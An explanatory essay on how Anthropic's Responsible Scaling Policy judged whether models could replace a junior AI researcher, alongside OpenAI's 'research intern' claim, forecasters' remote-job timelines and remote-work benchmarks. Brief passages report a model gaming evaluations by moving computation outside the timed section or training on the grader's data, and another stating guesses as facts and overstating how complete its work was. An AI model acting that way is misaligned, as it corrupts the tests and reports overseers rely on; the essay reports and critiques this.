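Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. The policy lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, added AI research to the list four months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Anthropic feared that AI that could do this research might make the technology improve faster than anyone could evaluate it. It also wanted early warning of AI that might automate research in other fields.

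A model would cross the original threshold if it could either do the junior researcher's job or cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic split these into two thresholds in March 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from that May, defines acceleration as dramatic if effective compute grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated the average at 35-fold a year: 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from algorithms and threefold from improvements made after training. The threshold is therefore growth of about 1,000-fold in one year. Computing power and algorithms together account for about 12-fold growth in an average year, which is close to Aschenbrenner's tenfold, and the improvements made after training resemble what he called unhobbling.

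The junior researcher has no such number. The policy's appendix of detailed definitions just repeats the phrase.

If a model crossed the junior researcher threshold, Anthropic had to protect it against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. The company also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers had not intended and explaining how it had reduced those risks. Anthropic had already adopted this security standard by the time its models came near the threshold, so the written case was the main new obligation.

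Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

### Why entry-level and remote-only

Anthropic probably included "remote-only" because an AI can't do physical tasks such as carrying a server across a room. Without those words, the company could have argued for years that no model had fully automated the job. The restriction excludes little that matters, because AI research happens mostly at a computer. Anthropic probably chose "entry-level" so that the threshold would be reached early. A junior researcher works on projects that somebody else has chosen, so an AI could match one before it had the judgement to direct a research programme. Anthropic could then run thousands of copies of that AI.

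Other words make the threshold harder to reach. A new researcher at Anthropic is far more skilled than the median human in Altman's definition of AGI. The word "fully" also excludes an AI that could do only 90% of a junior researcher's work. With such an AI, one person could do what was left of ten junior jobs, and the company might stop hiring juniors almost entirely.

The phrase also doesn't specify how long the researcher has been in the job. A researcher needs a lot of help in her first week, but after a year she may be choosing her own experiments. An AI might work as well as she did in her first week and never improve.

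### From test scores to a staff survey

Anthropic's policy allowed it to rule out the threshold for early models by showing that they couldn't do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that fails at such tasks clearly can't do a researcher's whole job. Once models could do them, Anthropic had to test for the threshold itself.

It used a set of AI research tasks with measurable results. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with two earlier ones. (A system card is the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model.)

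| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speeding up low-level code (best result)** | 252 times faster | 190 times faster | 399 times faster |
| **Speeding up language model training (average)** | 17 times faster | 34 times faster | 52 times faster |
| **Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better)** | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| **Training a simulated four-legged robot (highest score)** | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
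| **Writing a compiler for a new language (tests passed)** | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview did best on every task, although Opus 4.6 had done slightly or clearly worse than its predecessor on three of the five. It is hard to tell from such scores whether a model could do a researcher's job, which also requires noticing when a result is suspiciously good. In some trials, Mythos Preview moved its computation outside the timed section, or found the data that the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those trials from the scores, but a supervisor would want to know about them.

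In a February 2026 update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It was therefore doing much of what the threshold would have required without having to decide whether a model had crossed it. This is a sensible response to a threshold that nobody can measure well, at least while the precaution requires no more than writing a long report.

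For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the subjective part included a survey of 18 Anthropic employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on scaffolding, the software and tools that surround a model. Respondents thought it was weaker than senior researchers in areas including managing its own work on week-long tasks.

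These answers don't give a clear verdict. If the one person was right, the model was good enough to replace a junior researcher, even though 17 colleagues disagreed. But that person may have worked in an area where the model was unusually strong, or may have had a low opinion of junior researchers. The answers about scaffolding matter too, because under the 2025 policy Anthropic had to allow for improvements that developers could make to a finished model without any surprising advance. Four of the 18 people gave even odds, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the model was safely below the threshold.

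It no longer had to, because it had dropped the junior researcher from its policy six weeks earlier.

In its February risk report, Anthropic used an earlier survey of this kind to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it automated the work completely. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field pointed the same way.

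### Replacing one junior researcher with the whole staff

The third version of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, describes a much more powerful system. Its new wording, quoted in Business Today (2026), concerns AI that could take over all the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" or greatly speed it up. For AI research, a model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Dramatic acceleration also still counts. Anthropic clarified in April that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling its researchers' productivity.

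Anthropic presented the new version as a comprehensive rewrite, built around regular reports on the combined risk from all its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The objection is fair for at least the junior researcher threshold, because Anthropic adopted a threshold that was much easier to rule out two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out the old one. An AI that replaced every junior researcher and no senior one would have crossed the old threshold but would not meet the new condition about replacing staff. In Anthropic's defence, it kept writing the risk reports, and a single junior researcher may have been a poor measure of danger.

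Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives its fullest account of a judgement under the new wording. Anthropic had stopped running its automated research tests because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. The most important evidence was now the staff's experience of using the model every day. They found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored key instructions. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". This answers the question posed by the new wording but gives less information about junior researchers.

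The company also had a more realistic test, CoBench. A model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks an AI that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Of all these tests, CoBench comes closest to giving an AI the information that a new hire would have. But it covers only one part of a researcher's job, and the 85% threshold is a judgement by Anthropic's experts.

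### Is progress twice as fast?

The second condition, a doubled pace of progress, also takes a lot of judgement to assess, though it looks more objective. Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive on average, while Anthropic estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Both estimates can be right. If experiments take 40% of a project's time and AI makes only the rest four times faster, the project takes 55% of its former time (40% plus 15%), which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

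The staff may also have overestimated, as METR suspected. Commenters in a forum thread started by wunan had the same doubt about another Anthropic system card, in which heavy users reported a median speedup of two times and a mean of more than three. One commenter recalled a METR study that found people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

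METR then studied the question for 11 weeks, using internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8, just below the threshold, but a slightly different choice of benchmarks would put the figure above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

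Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November as on its predecessors. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed, citing METR's estimate. He described such decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them were good.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI used a similar description for a different purpose. In October 2025, Altman said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher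 a few days.

| | Anthropic's threshold until February 2026 | Anthropic's threshold since then | OpenAI's intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI must do** | All the work of one entry-level remote researcher | Replace the entire research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Well-defined tasks, some of them a few days long |
| **Who directs it** | Presumably the junior researcher's supervisor | Nobody on the research staff, if it has replaced them all | A human researcher |
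| **The company's verdict** | Not crossed by Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed by Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reached in September 2026 |

OpenAI's evidence shows that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, these figures measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents succeeded more often than they had in January, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

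Human interns need help too, so none of this contradicts OpenAI's announcement, but it shows how modest the definition is. A system that needs a person to choose its tasks and correct it during an afternoon's work could qualify as OpenAI's intern, but could not fully automate a job at Anthropic. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticises the company for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and grading the result.

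The same criticism applies to Anthropic, though its temptation was to understate what its AI could do. OpenAI had promised an intern by September and looked successful when it announced one. Anthropic would have taken on new obligations if it had announced that its AI could replace a junior researcher. In the same week of September, the two companies gave different answers, and each gave the one that was more convenient for it, but both may have been right because they were answering different questions.

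### How far to trust the experts

The threshold was easy to picture, but deciding when a model had reached it still required a procedure, and much of that procedure was asking experts what they thought. There is a good case for asking them, because people who work with a model every day see whether it recovers from a bad result or understands what a colleague wanted, which tests often miss. Their impressions also matched other evidence. When METR tested Mythos 5.1, the model did worst on the tasks that needed the most judgement and open-ended reasoning, the same weakness an Anthropic researcher described in an interview.

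Tests chosen in advance can also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic gave this as a reason for not writing particular tests into its policy, and by September 2026 it had stopped running the research tasks it used for Opus 4.6. Companies also rely on opinion to judge human hires, since a manager usually decides whether a new researcher has passed probation. But that manager has seen many junior researchers succeed or fail, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems in that role. A manager can also correct a mistake later, while a safety policy is supposed to have safeguards ready before they are needed.

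The case against is mostly that the experts are few and work for the company that would have to act on their answer. Outsiders also can't easily check their judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Experts may also get used to gradual change. In discussing biological risks, Mowshowitz worried that modest improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single model standing out. A researcher who compares each new model with the last could easily overlook a similar buildup in models' ability to do the junior researcher's job.

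These are reasons to survey experts more carefully rather than abandon the surveys. METR recommended surveying more people, framing the questions better and offering finer answer options. A company could also announce beforehand how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. With 18 respondents, one yes is probably too few, and waiting for all 18 would be reckless. Any number in between would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company would have chosen it before knowing the result.

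## Forecasting questions about remote jobs

When Anthropic had to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher, it could ask its own staff. Forecasters need an answer that people with opposite expectations will accept, because they want to compare their forecasts with what happens. A common way to do this is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 gets a penalty of 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. But if half the forecasters think AGI has arrived and the other half disagree, nobody can score the forecasts.

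People who can't agree on what general intelligence is may still agree on whether an AI can do an accountant's work. Some forecasters therefore replaced "AGI" with a claim about jobs. They later narrowed the claim to remote jobs so that they didn't have to guess when robots would improve.

### Any job for $25 an hour

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its view of AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, explained AGI by describing a world in which "for any human who can do any job, there is a computer program" that can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. The program could differ from job to job, so a large enough set of narrow programs would qualify.

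The price makes this more exact than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which doesn't mention cost, but whether an AI at that price saves money depends on the job. At $25 an hour, an AI costs $52,000 for a full-time year. The hospital-bed company pays its average office employee $95,000, so it would save nearly half. It pays its average factory, warehouse or delivery worker $45,000, so an AI could meet the definition in those jobs and still cost more than the person.

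Beckstead would also count AGI as developed if AI transformed the world as profoundly as those programs would, even if it couldn't do every job at that wage. He put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Entrants could win by changing these probabilities, and a panel of superforecasters could award prizes that the Fund had unfairly withheld. The Fund therefore needed a definition that people could argue about, but it never had to rule on whether AGI had arrived. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the competition closed, so the Fund never settled the arguments, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

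Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. It called AGI "notoriously thorny" to define and settled on AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". This definition avoids the problem with the warehouse worker's wage. It also requires the AI to be able to learn, although the developer could do the training before any firm used the AI.

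### Four years, 13 years or 40

Neither competition limited the work to what could be done on a computer. In *AI Timelines*, a written conversation on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of "current fully remote jobs". Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

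The wording came from one of Cotra's slide decks. During the conversation she also called such systems "drop-in replacements", whether or not anyone had put them to work. She said this seven months before Aschenbrenner's essay, so she deserves some credit for the phrase as well as for the earlier "virtual professional".

Kokotajlo and Cotra both expected developers to build the first such AI from language models, and estimated how much more effective compute this would take. But Cotra thought models were still poor at learning unfamiliar things. The human brain evolved to hunt antelope but can also run a company, and she saw nothing comparable in AI. She also thought models behaved erratically when given strange inputs. She expected developers to get around both weaknesses with larger models and a lot of tinkering, which would take time. Kokotajlo agreed that the weaknesses existed but thought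 they would shrink quickly. He thought AI didn't have to avoid mistakes as long as it noticed them and recovered.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed less than their medians suggest. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, while Kokotajlo gave about 50%. Cotra expected progress to slow after that, because AI companies could increase their computing power quickly by spending more only until a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. They would then have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. She therefore thought that if AI couldn't replace those jobs by the early date, it could take a long time to get there, so her median was 13 years.

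They also disagreed about how to allow for delay. Hofstadter's law is the half-joking rule that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Erdil thought forecasters should therefore multiply their time estimates. Kokotajlo thought this was right for a plan made of imagined steps but wrong for a trend, since nobody halves the slope of a graph of computer speeds just because projects run late. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. He found it very implausible that he should add another 15 years.

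Erdil's median of 40 years came mostly from doubting the whole method of forecasting AGI from computing power. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think such models had captured most of what mattered. He would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of the models, but if they were wrong, he saw no clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. For example, if the chance of automation within 40 years is 85% when the models are right and 15% when they are wrong, weighting the two cases equally gives 50%, which makes the median 40 years. Such doubts also produce a long tail, and Erdil put the chance of waiting more than 175 years at one in five.

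In the meantime, Erdil expected that a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year in ten years, and that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five. Both happened much sooner. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in 2025, and Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion by May 2026. Erdil's prediction that AI would be valuable and impressive for years before it could take over an ordinary job has held up better.

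Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a story in which AI advanced very quickly. For each point in the story, the others estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if everything up to that point came true.

| The story so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing has happened yet** | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| **Early 2025:** an agent plays some unfamiliar games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
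| **Late 2025:** millions of people treat an AI as a coworker and assistant | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| **Early 2026:** an AI does basically all the research at the company that made it | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra. Erdil had taken the last stage to mean that AI was doing all the work of running the company. He explained that if AI did only the research, his estimate would be far below 95% and might not rise at all.

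In 2023 Kokotajlo expected that once events reached the late 2025 stage of the story, he would be 90% sure that AGI would arrive by 2027. A few years later he judged that they had roughly reached that stage, some months behind the story. Yet in spring 2026 his median even for an Automated Coder, a milestone that covers only programming, was mid 2028. Apparently it is hard to predict how convincing evidence will seem when it arrives.

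### How the three forecasts moved

| | November 2023 | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo** | 2027 | 2027, for AGI | Mid 2028 for an Automated Coder (spring); superintelligence in 2027 (November) |
| **Cotra** | About 2036 | Early 2030s | 5% chance by the end of 2026 of AI that matches top experts (January) |
| **Erdil** | About 2063 | About 2055, then about 2045 | 2040, for full automation (November) |

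Cotra explained why she had changed her view in a comment on the conversation in early 2025. She had helped to fund tests of tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours, and AI agents were mastering them about twice as fast as she had expected. She now roughly agreed with another forecaster, who placed himself at the geometric mean of her old view (13 years) and Kokotajlo's (four years), which is about seven years.

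She hesitated because she had expected to have an assistant by then that could book flights and restaurants, but agents were still of no use to her. Programmers found them useful, but few other people did. Kokotajlo gave this little weight because he expected good assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence.

Erdil first cut his median from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI's scores and revenue had grown faster than he expected. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) cut it again to about 20 years and gave a 30% chance of "full automation of remote work" within ten years.

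He argued that no benchmark captured the ability to automate remote work, so he measured progress in money. Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year of US wages. He multiplied this by four to get a world figure of about $30 trillion, then reduced it to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs. He estimated that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 the company had been adding a steady $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years.

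Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since then. He also estimated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year might buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, and he thought AI's work might plausibly overtake people's at that point.

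The revenue threshold may be too high, because companies may pay less for AI than they now pay people. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, revenue of $2 trillion would be enough, and an industry that doubles its revenue every year would reach that more than three years before the full threshold. Revenue also measures work that companies have already handed over, whereas in 2023 Erdil estimated when AI would be *able* to replace people, which comes earlier. He halved his median despite switching to a harder target, so the drop probably understates how much his views changed.

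Forecasters moved their dates a little later for much of 2025 and then earlier again. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison of well-known forecasters, found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch treated all the forecasts as predicting when AI could do most cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but it admitted that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some.

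In her latest forecasts, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be nearly fully automated by December, and a 5% chance that AI would by then be at least as good as top experts at virtually everything cognitive. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on the same blog, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

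In mid 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, changed its method to rely most on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at two, and thought AI would amount to an Automated Coder when uplift reached about 20. He estimated that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would take about 21 months to grow from one to 19, which is a little over four doublings. The group's full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development. The forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival will not count against them if a government slows AI down.

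By the time Kokotajlo and Erdil debated in November 2026, the gap between their forecasts had shrunk from 36 years to about 13, mostly because Erdil had changed his. The comparison is rough, because they were no longer forecasting the same thing.

### Questions anyone can bet on

Forecasting sites have posted questions about the remote worker, with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In December 2024, Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* stood at 61%. The answer is yes if a company has made something that "roughly equates to" the worker in *Situational Awareness*, even if only its own staff can use it.

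If Aschenbrenner says whether his prediction has come true, his answer is final. Otherwise Mowshowitz, who created the question, will decide. Aschenbrenner has a reason to find that his own prediction came true, and one bettor said that letting Mowshowitz decide alone would lower their estimate from about 60% to about 50%. Another bettor couldn't tell whether an AI that was a very good software engineer would be enough, or whether it had to be able to do any remote job.

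Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* has much stricter criteria. It resolves yes only if, by 1 January 2027, AI has fully automated every remote job that the law doesn't reserve for a person, with no human involvement. Bettors gave this a 6% chance in July 2025, which now looks too high. The criteria don't cover a case one bettor asked about, in which AI could do all the jobs but companies hadn't had time to switch.

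Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* requires AI to match professionals who earn up to the median for their job in "at least 95% of remote jobs that exist in 2024". But a widespread consensus among AI researchers overrides this test. If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the question resolves in favor of whoever has made the most progress.

Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* resolves according to the official leaderboard of a test made of freelance projects. In March 2026 bettors gave 2027 a 65% chance of being the year. Using a published score should make the question easy to resolve without arguments about judgement, though completing freelance projects is different from holding a job.

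On Metaculus, forecasters give probabilities instead of placing bets, and the questions about AI and jobs are mostly about numbers of workers. In June 2026, 15 forecasters answering *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* expected that AI working end to end would have replaced 9.75% of current workers in 2030. The larger *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* takes its occupations and employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it doesn't need a panel of judges.

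| US employment compared with 2025, forecast on 5 December 2026 | 2030 median | 2035 median | 2035 middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All workers** | 0.9% lower | 2.2% lower | 11.3% lower to 4.5% higher |
| **Software developers** | 6.7% lower | 10.4% lower | 31.8% lower to 4.9% higher |
| **Financial specialists** | 3.3% lower | 9.7% lower | 26.8% lower to 3.6% higher |
| **Registered nurses** | 7.7% higher | 11.8% higher | 1.4% higher to 28.7% higher |

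These Metaculus forecasts are far from 99% of remote jobs, but they contradict Kokotajlo, or even Erdil, less directly than they seem to. Employment depends on how much work people want done as well as on what AI can do. If AI made financial analysis much cheaper, companies might buy more of it and keep as many analysts as before. Employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Metaculus tries to separate AI's effect from other causes by asking what would happen if AI's scores stopped improving. In that case, forecasters expect total employment to be 0.7% higher in 2035, about three percentage points above their main forecast.

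### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

Anyone who wanted to resolve Habryka's question would have to make several choices. "Current" fixes the list of jobs at November 2023, which keeps the standard from changing but means that AI could meet it while many people held new remote jobs that AI couldn't do. "Fully remote" excludes the hospital-bed company's analyst if she has to count beds in the warehouse once a year, so AI could meet the standard without being able to do her job.

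It also matters whether the 99% refers to jobs or tasks. A comment below the conversation restated the forecast as 99% of remote tasks, a much easier threshold for AI to reach. If every job had 100 tasks and AI could do 99 of them in each, it could do 99% of the tasks without being able to do any job in full.

A 99% threshold leaves room for very few jobs that AI can't do, while 90% would leave room for a whole profession. Some remote workers, such as counsellors, may have clients who want to talk to a human. If such workers make up more than 1% of the list and their clients' preference counts, AI could not reach 99% however much it improved.

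Habryka's question doesn't mention cost or quality. Quality includes reliability, which averages can hide. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that when AI has an average success rate of 50% across a group of tasks, it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. An employer can let the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but still needs a person for those it never completes.

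The following example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose all fully remote workers belong to five groups, and a new AI can do their work as follows.

| Jobs | Share of remote workers | Human pay per hour | AI's cost for the same work | Quality of the AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer support and bookkeeping** | 60% | $28 | $4 | Better than the median worker's |
| **Programming and analysis** | 32% | $50 | $20 | Better than the median worker's |
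| **Law and specialist engineering** | 4% | $90 | $60 | Equal to the median worker's |
| **Managing large projects** | 3.5% | $70 | $40 | Below the median, but employers would accept it |
| **Counselling** | 0.5% | $35 | $5 | Clients won't accept it |

Companies are slow to change, so AI is actually doing only 20% of these jobs.

| Version of the question | Share that meets it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
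| **90% automatable, median quality, at most $25 an hour** | 92% | Yes |
| **95% automatable, median quality, at most $25 an hour** | 92% | No |
| **95% automatable, median quality, at most human pay** | 96% | Yes |
| **99% automatable, median quality, at most human pay** | 96% | No |
| **99% automatable, acceptable quality, at most human pay** | 99.5% | Yes |
| **90% automated** | 20% | No |

With a 95% threshold, the same AI passes at Open Philanthropy's price but fails at the Future Fund's. A question with a higher percentage can also be easier. The AI passes one version at 99% and fails another at 95%, because the first allows mediocre work and a higher price. Someone who compares two forecasts by their percentages alone could easily misjudge which question is harder.

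### Automatable and automated

The largest difference in the example is between what AI could do and what it is doing. Kokotajlo expected this gap to last about a day for AI research, because AI would already be doing most of the work and the companies would be eager to hand over the rest. He thought the wider economy would take longer, since there would be too few chips to replace everyone at once and many employers would not dismiss people immediately. A commenter estimated a delay of roughly a decade for most businesses. Erdil expected a delay of a few years, perhaps as many as ten, even if companies could run perfect digital copies of productive people.

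A forecaster who wants a checkable answer may therefore prefer "automated" to "automatable", because statisticians can count workers. Metaculus' *How many people will work in these AI-automatable jobs in the US* (2024), for example, has "automatable" in its title, but forecasters only had to predict how many people would hold certain jobs in May 2025. Their median forecast was 348,000. The count will give a clear answer, but it will be weak evidence of what AI could have done.

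Headcounts can also lag far behind technology. A forecaster on the Metaculus hub cites photo processing workers, whose number took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete.

"Fully automated" is also ambiguous. *Full automation is a slippery metric* uses the example of self-driving cars, which still have people watching remotely who can step in. A company might similarly keep one analyst to oversee a hundred AI systems. Nearly all the work would be automated, but a judge who insisted on no human involvement would have to resolve the question as no.

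"Automatable" avoids these problems by ignoring what companies choose to do, but nobody can observe it directly. Evidence from the economy can confirm that a job is automatable, such as when an AI does it well for months, but is much worse at showing that a job isn't. If a person still does the job, the AI might be incapable of it, the manager might not have tried the AI, or the law might require a human.

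### How resolvable is the target?

The 2023 conversation is good evidence that remote jobs are a better target for forecasts than AGI. Habryka chose the question so that the forecasters wouldn't misunderstand each other, and although their medians differed tenfold, they spent most of their time on real disagreements about learning, delay and computing power. They had trouble when they turned to Kokotajlo's story, which ended with AGI "by whatever definition is your favorite". Erdil's 95% then took several messages to explain, and he complained that his answer depended on what AGI was supposed to mean.

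The target is also easy to judge when AI is far from meeting it or has clearly met it. In 2026 nobody can plausibly claim that AI could replace 99% of remote workers, and if companies can one day give any remote job to an AI and get good work back, few people will deny that the target has been met. Even then, people could still disagree about whether AI meets definitions based on consciousness or "true understanding". The choices about cost, quality and percentage make the target hard to judge only between these two extremes.

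How long that period lasts depends on how fast AI improves, so precise wording matters most to the forecasters who expect the longest wait. Cotra expected AI to meet every plausible definition of AGI within a few years, so a vague question could shift her date by only that much. Erdil expected AI to meet some definitions before others, and thought some systems would pass for human in casual conversation but be unable to do an ordinary job. At the slower pace he expected, AI might take decades to go from 90% of remote jobs to 99%.

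A trial could test whether jobs are "automatable." A panel would draw jobs at random from the 2023 list and give each one to an AI for three months, with a human doing the same job for comparison. The employer would judge the work without knowing whether the AI or the human had done it. If the panel drew 299 jobs and the AI succeeded at all of them, the panel could be 95% confident that the AI could do at least 99% of the jobs on the list, because an AI that could do fewer would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at all 299. For a 90% threshold, 29 successes in a row would be enough. At the hospital-bed company's average office salary, paying 299 people for three months would cost about $7 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

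The harder part would be finding 299 employers willing to open their files to an AI, and keeping people who talk to both workers every day from learning which one was the AI. Developers might also release a better model before the trial ended. None of these Manifold or Metaculus questions requires anything like this trial, so resolving a question about what AI *could* do still depends on someone's opinion.

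Kokotajlo and Erdil came up with a smaller test over dinner. Kokotajlo had many ideas for AI experiments but couldn't write code. He expected that within four years, AI assistants could probably replace engineers in building most of them, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. By his account, Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. The test covers only one kind of remote job, and Kokotajlo would be judging his own forecast. But he would know from experience whether he still needed to hire an engineer, and no one has that kind of experience with 99% of remote jobs.

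## Tests modelled on hiring a remote worker

A trial in which hundreds of employers hire an AI for three months would be slow and expensive, so researchers have built cheaper tests. In these, an AI does a piece of paid work and graders check the result against a professional's standard. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three such tests in February. The best AI did at least as well as the professional on 74% of the tasks in one test, but on only 4% of the projects in another.

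### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the closest of these tests to hiring someone online. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The projects include architecture, product design, video animation, games and data analysis. The hospital-bed company might commission a similar project, such as an animation of how a new bed folds.

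The AI receives the client's written brief and the files the freelancer worked from, and has to deliver finished work, such as a video or a 3D model. It can't ask the client any questions. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few very large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

Three people compare each result with the freelancer's version. They decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI succeeds if most of them say yes. Its score, the "automation rate", is the percentage of projects on which it succeeds, with no partial credit for work that is almost good enough.

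The graders agreed with each other 94% of the time in the first round, when nearly all the AI work was bad and so easy to judge. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

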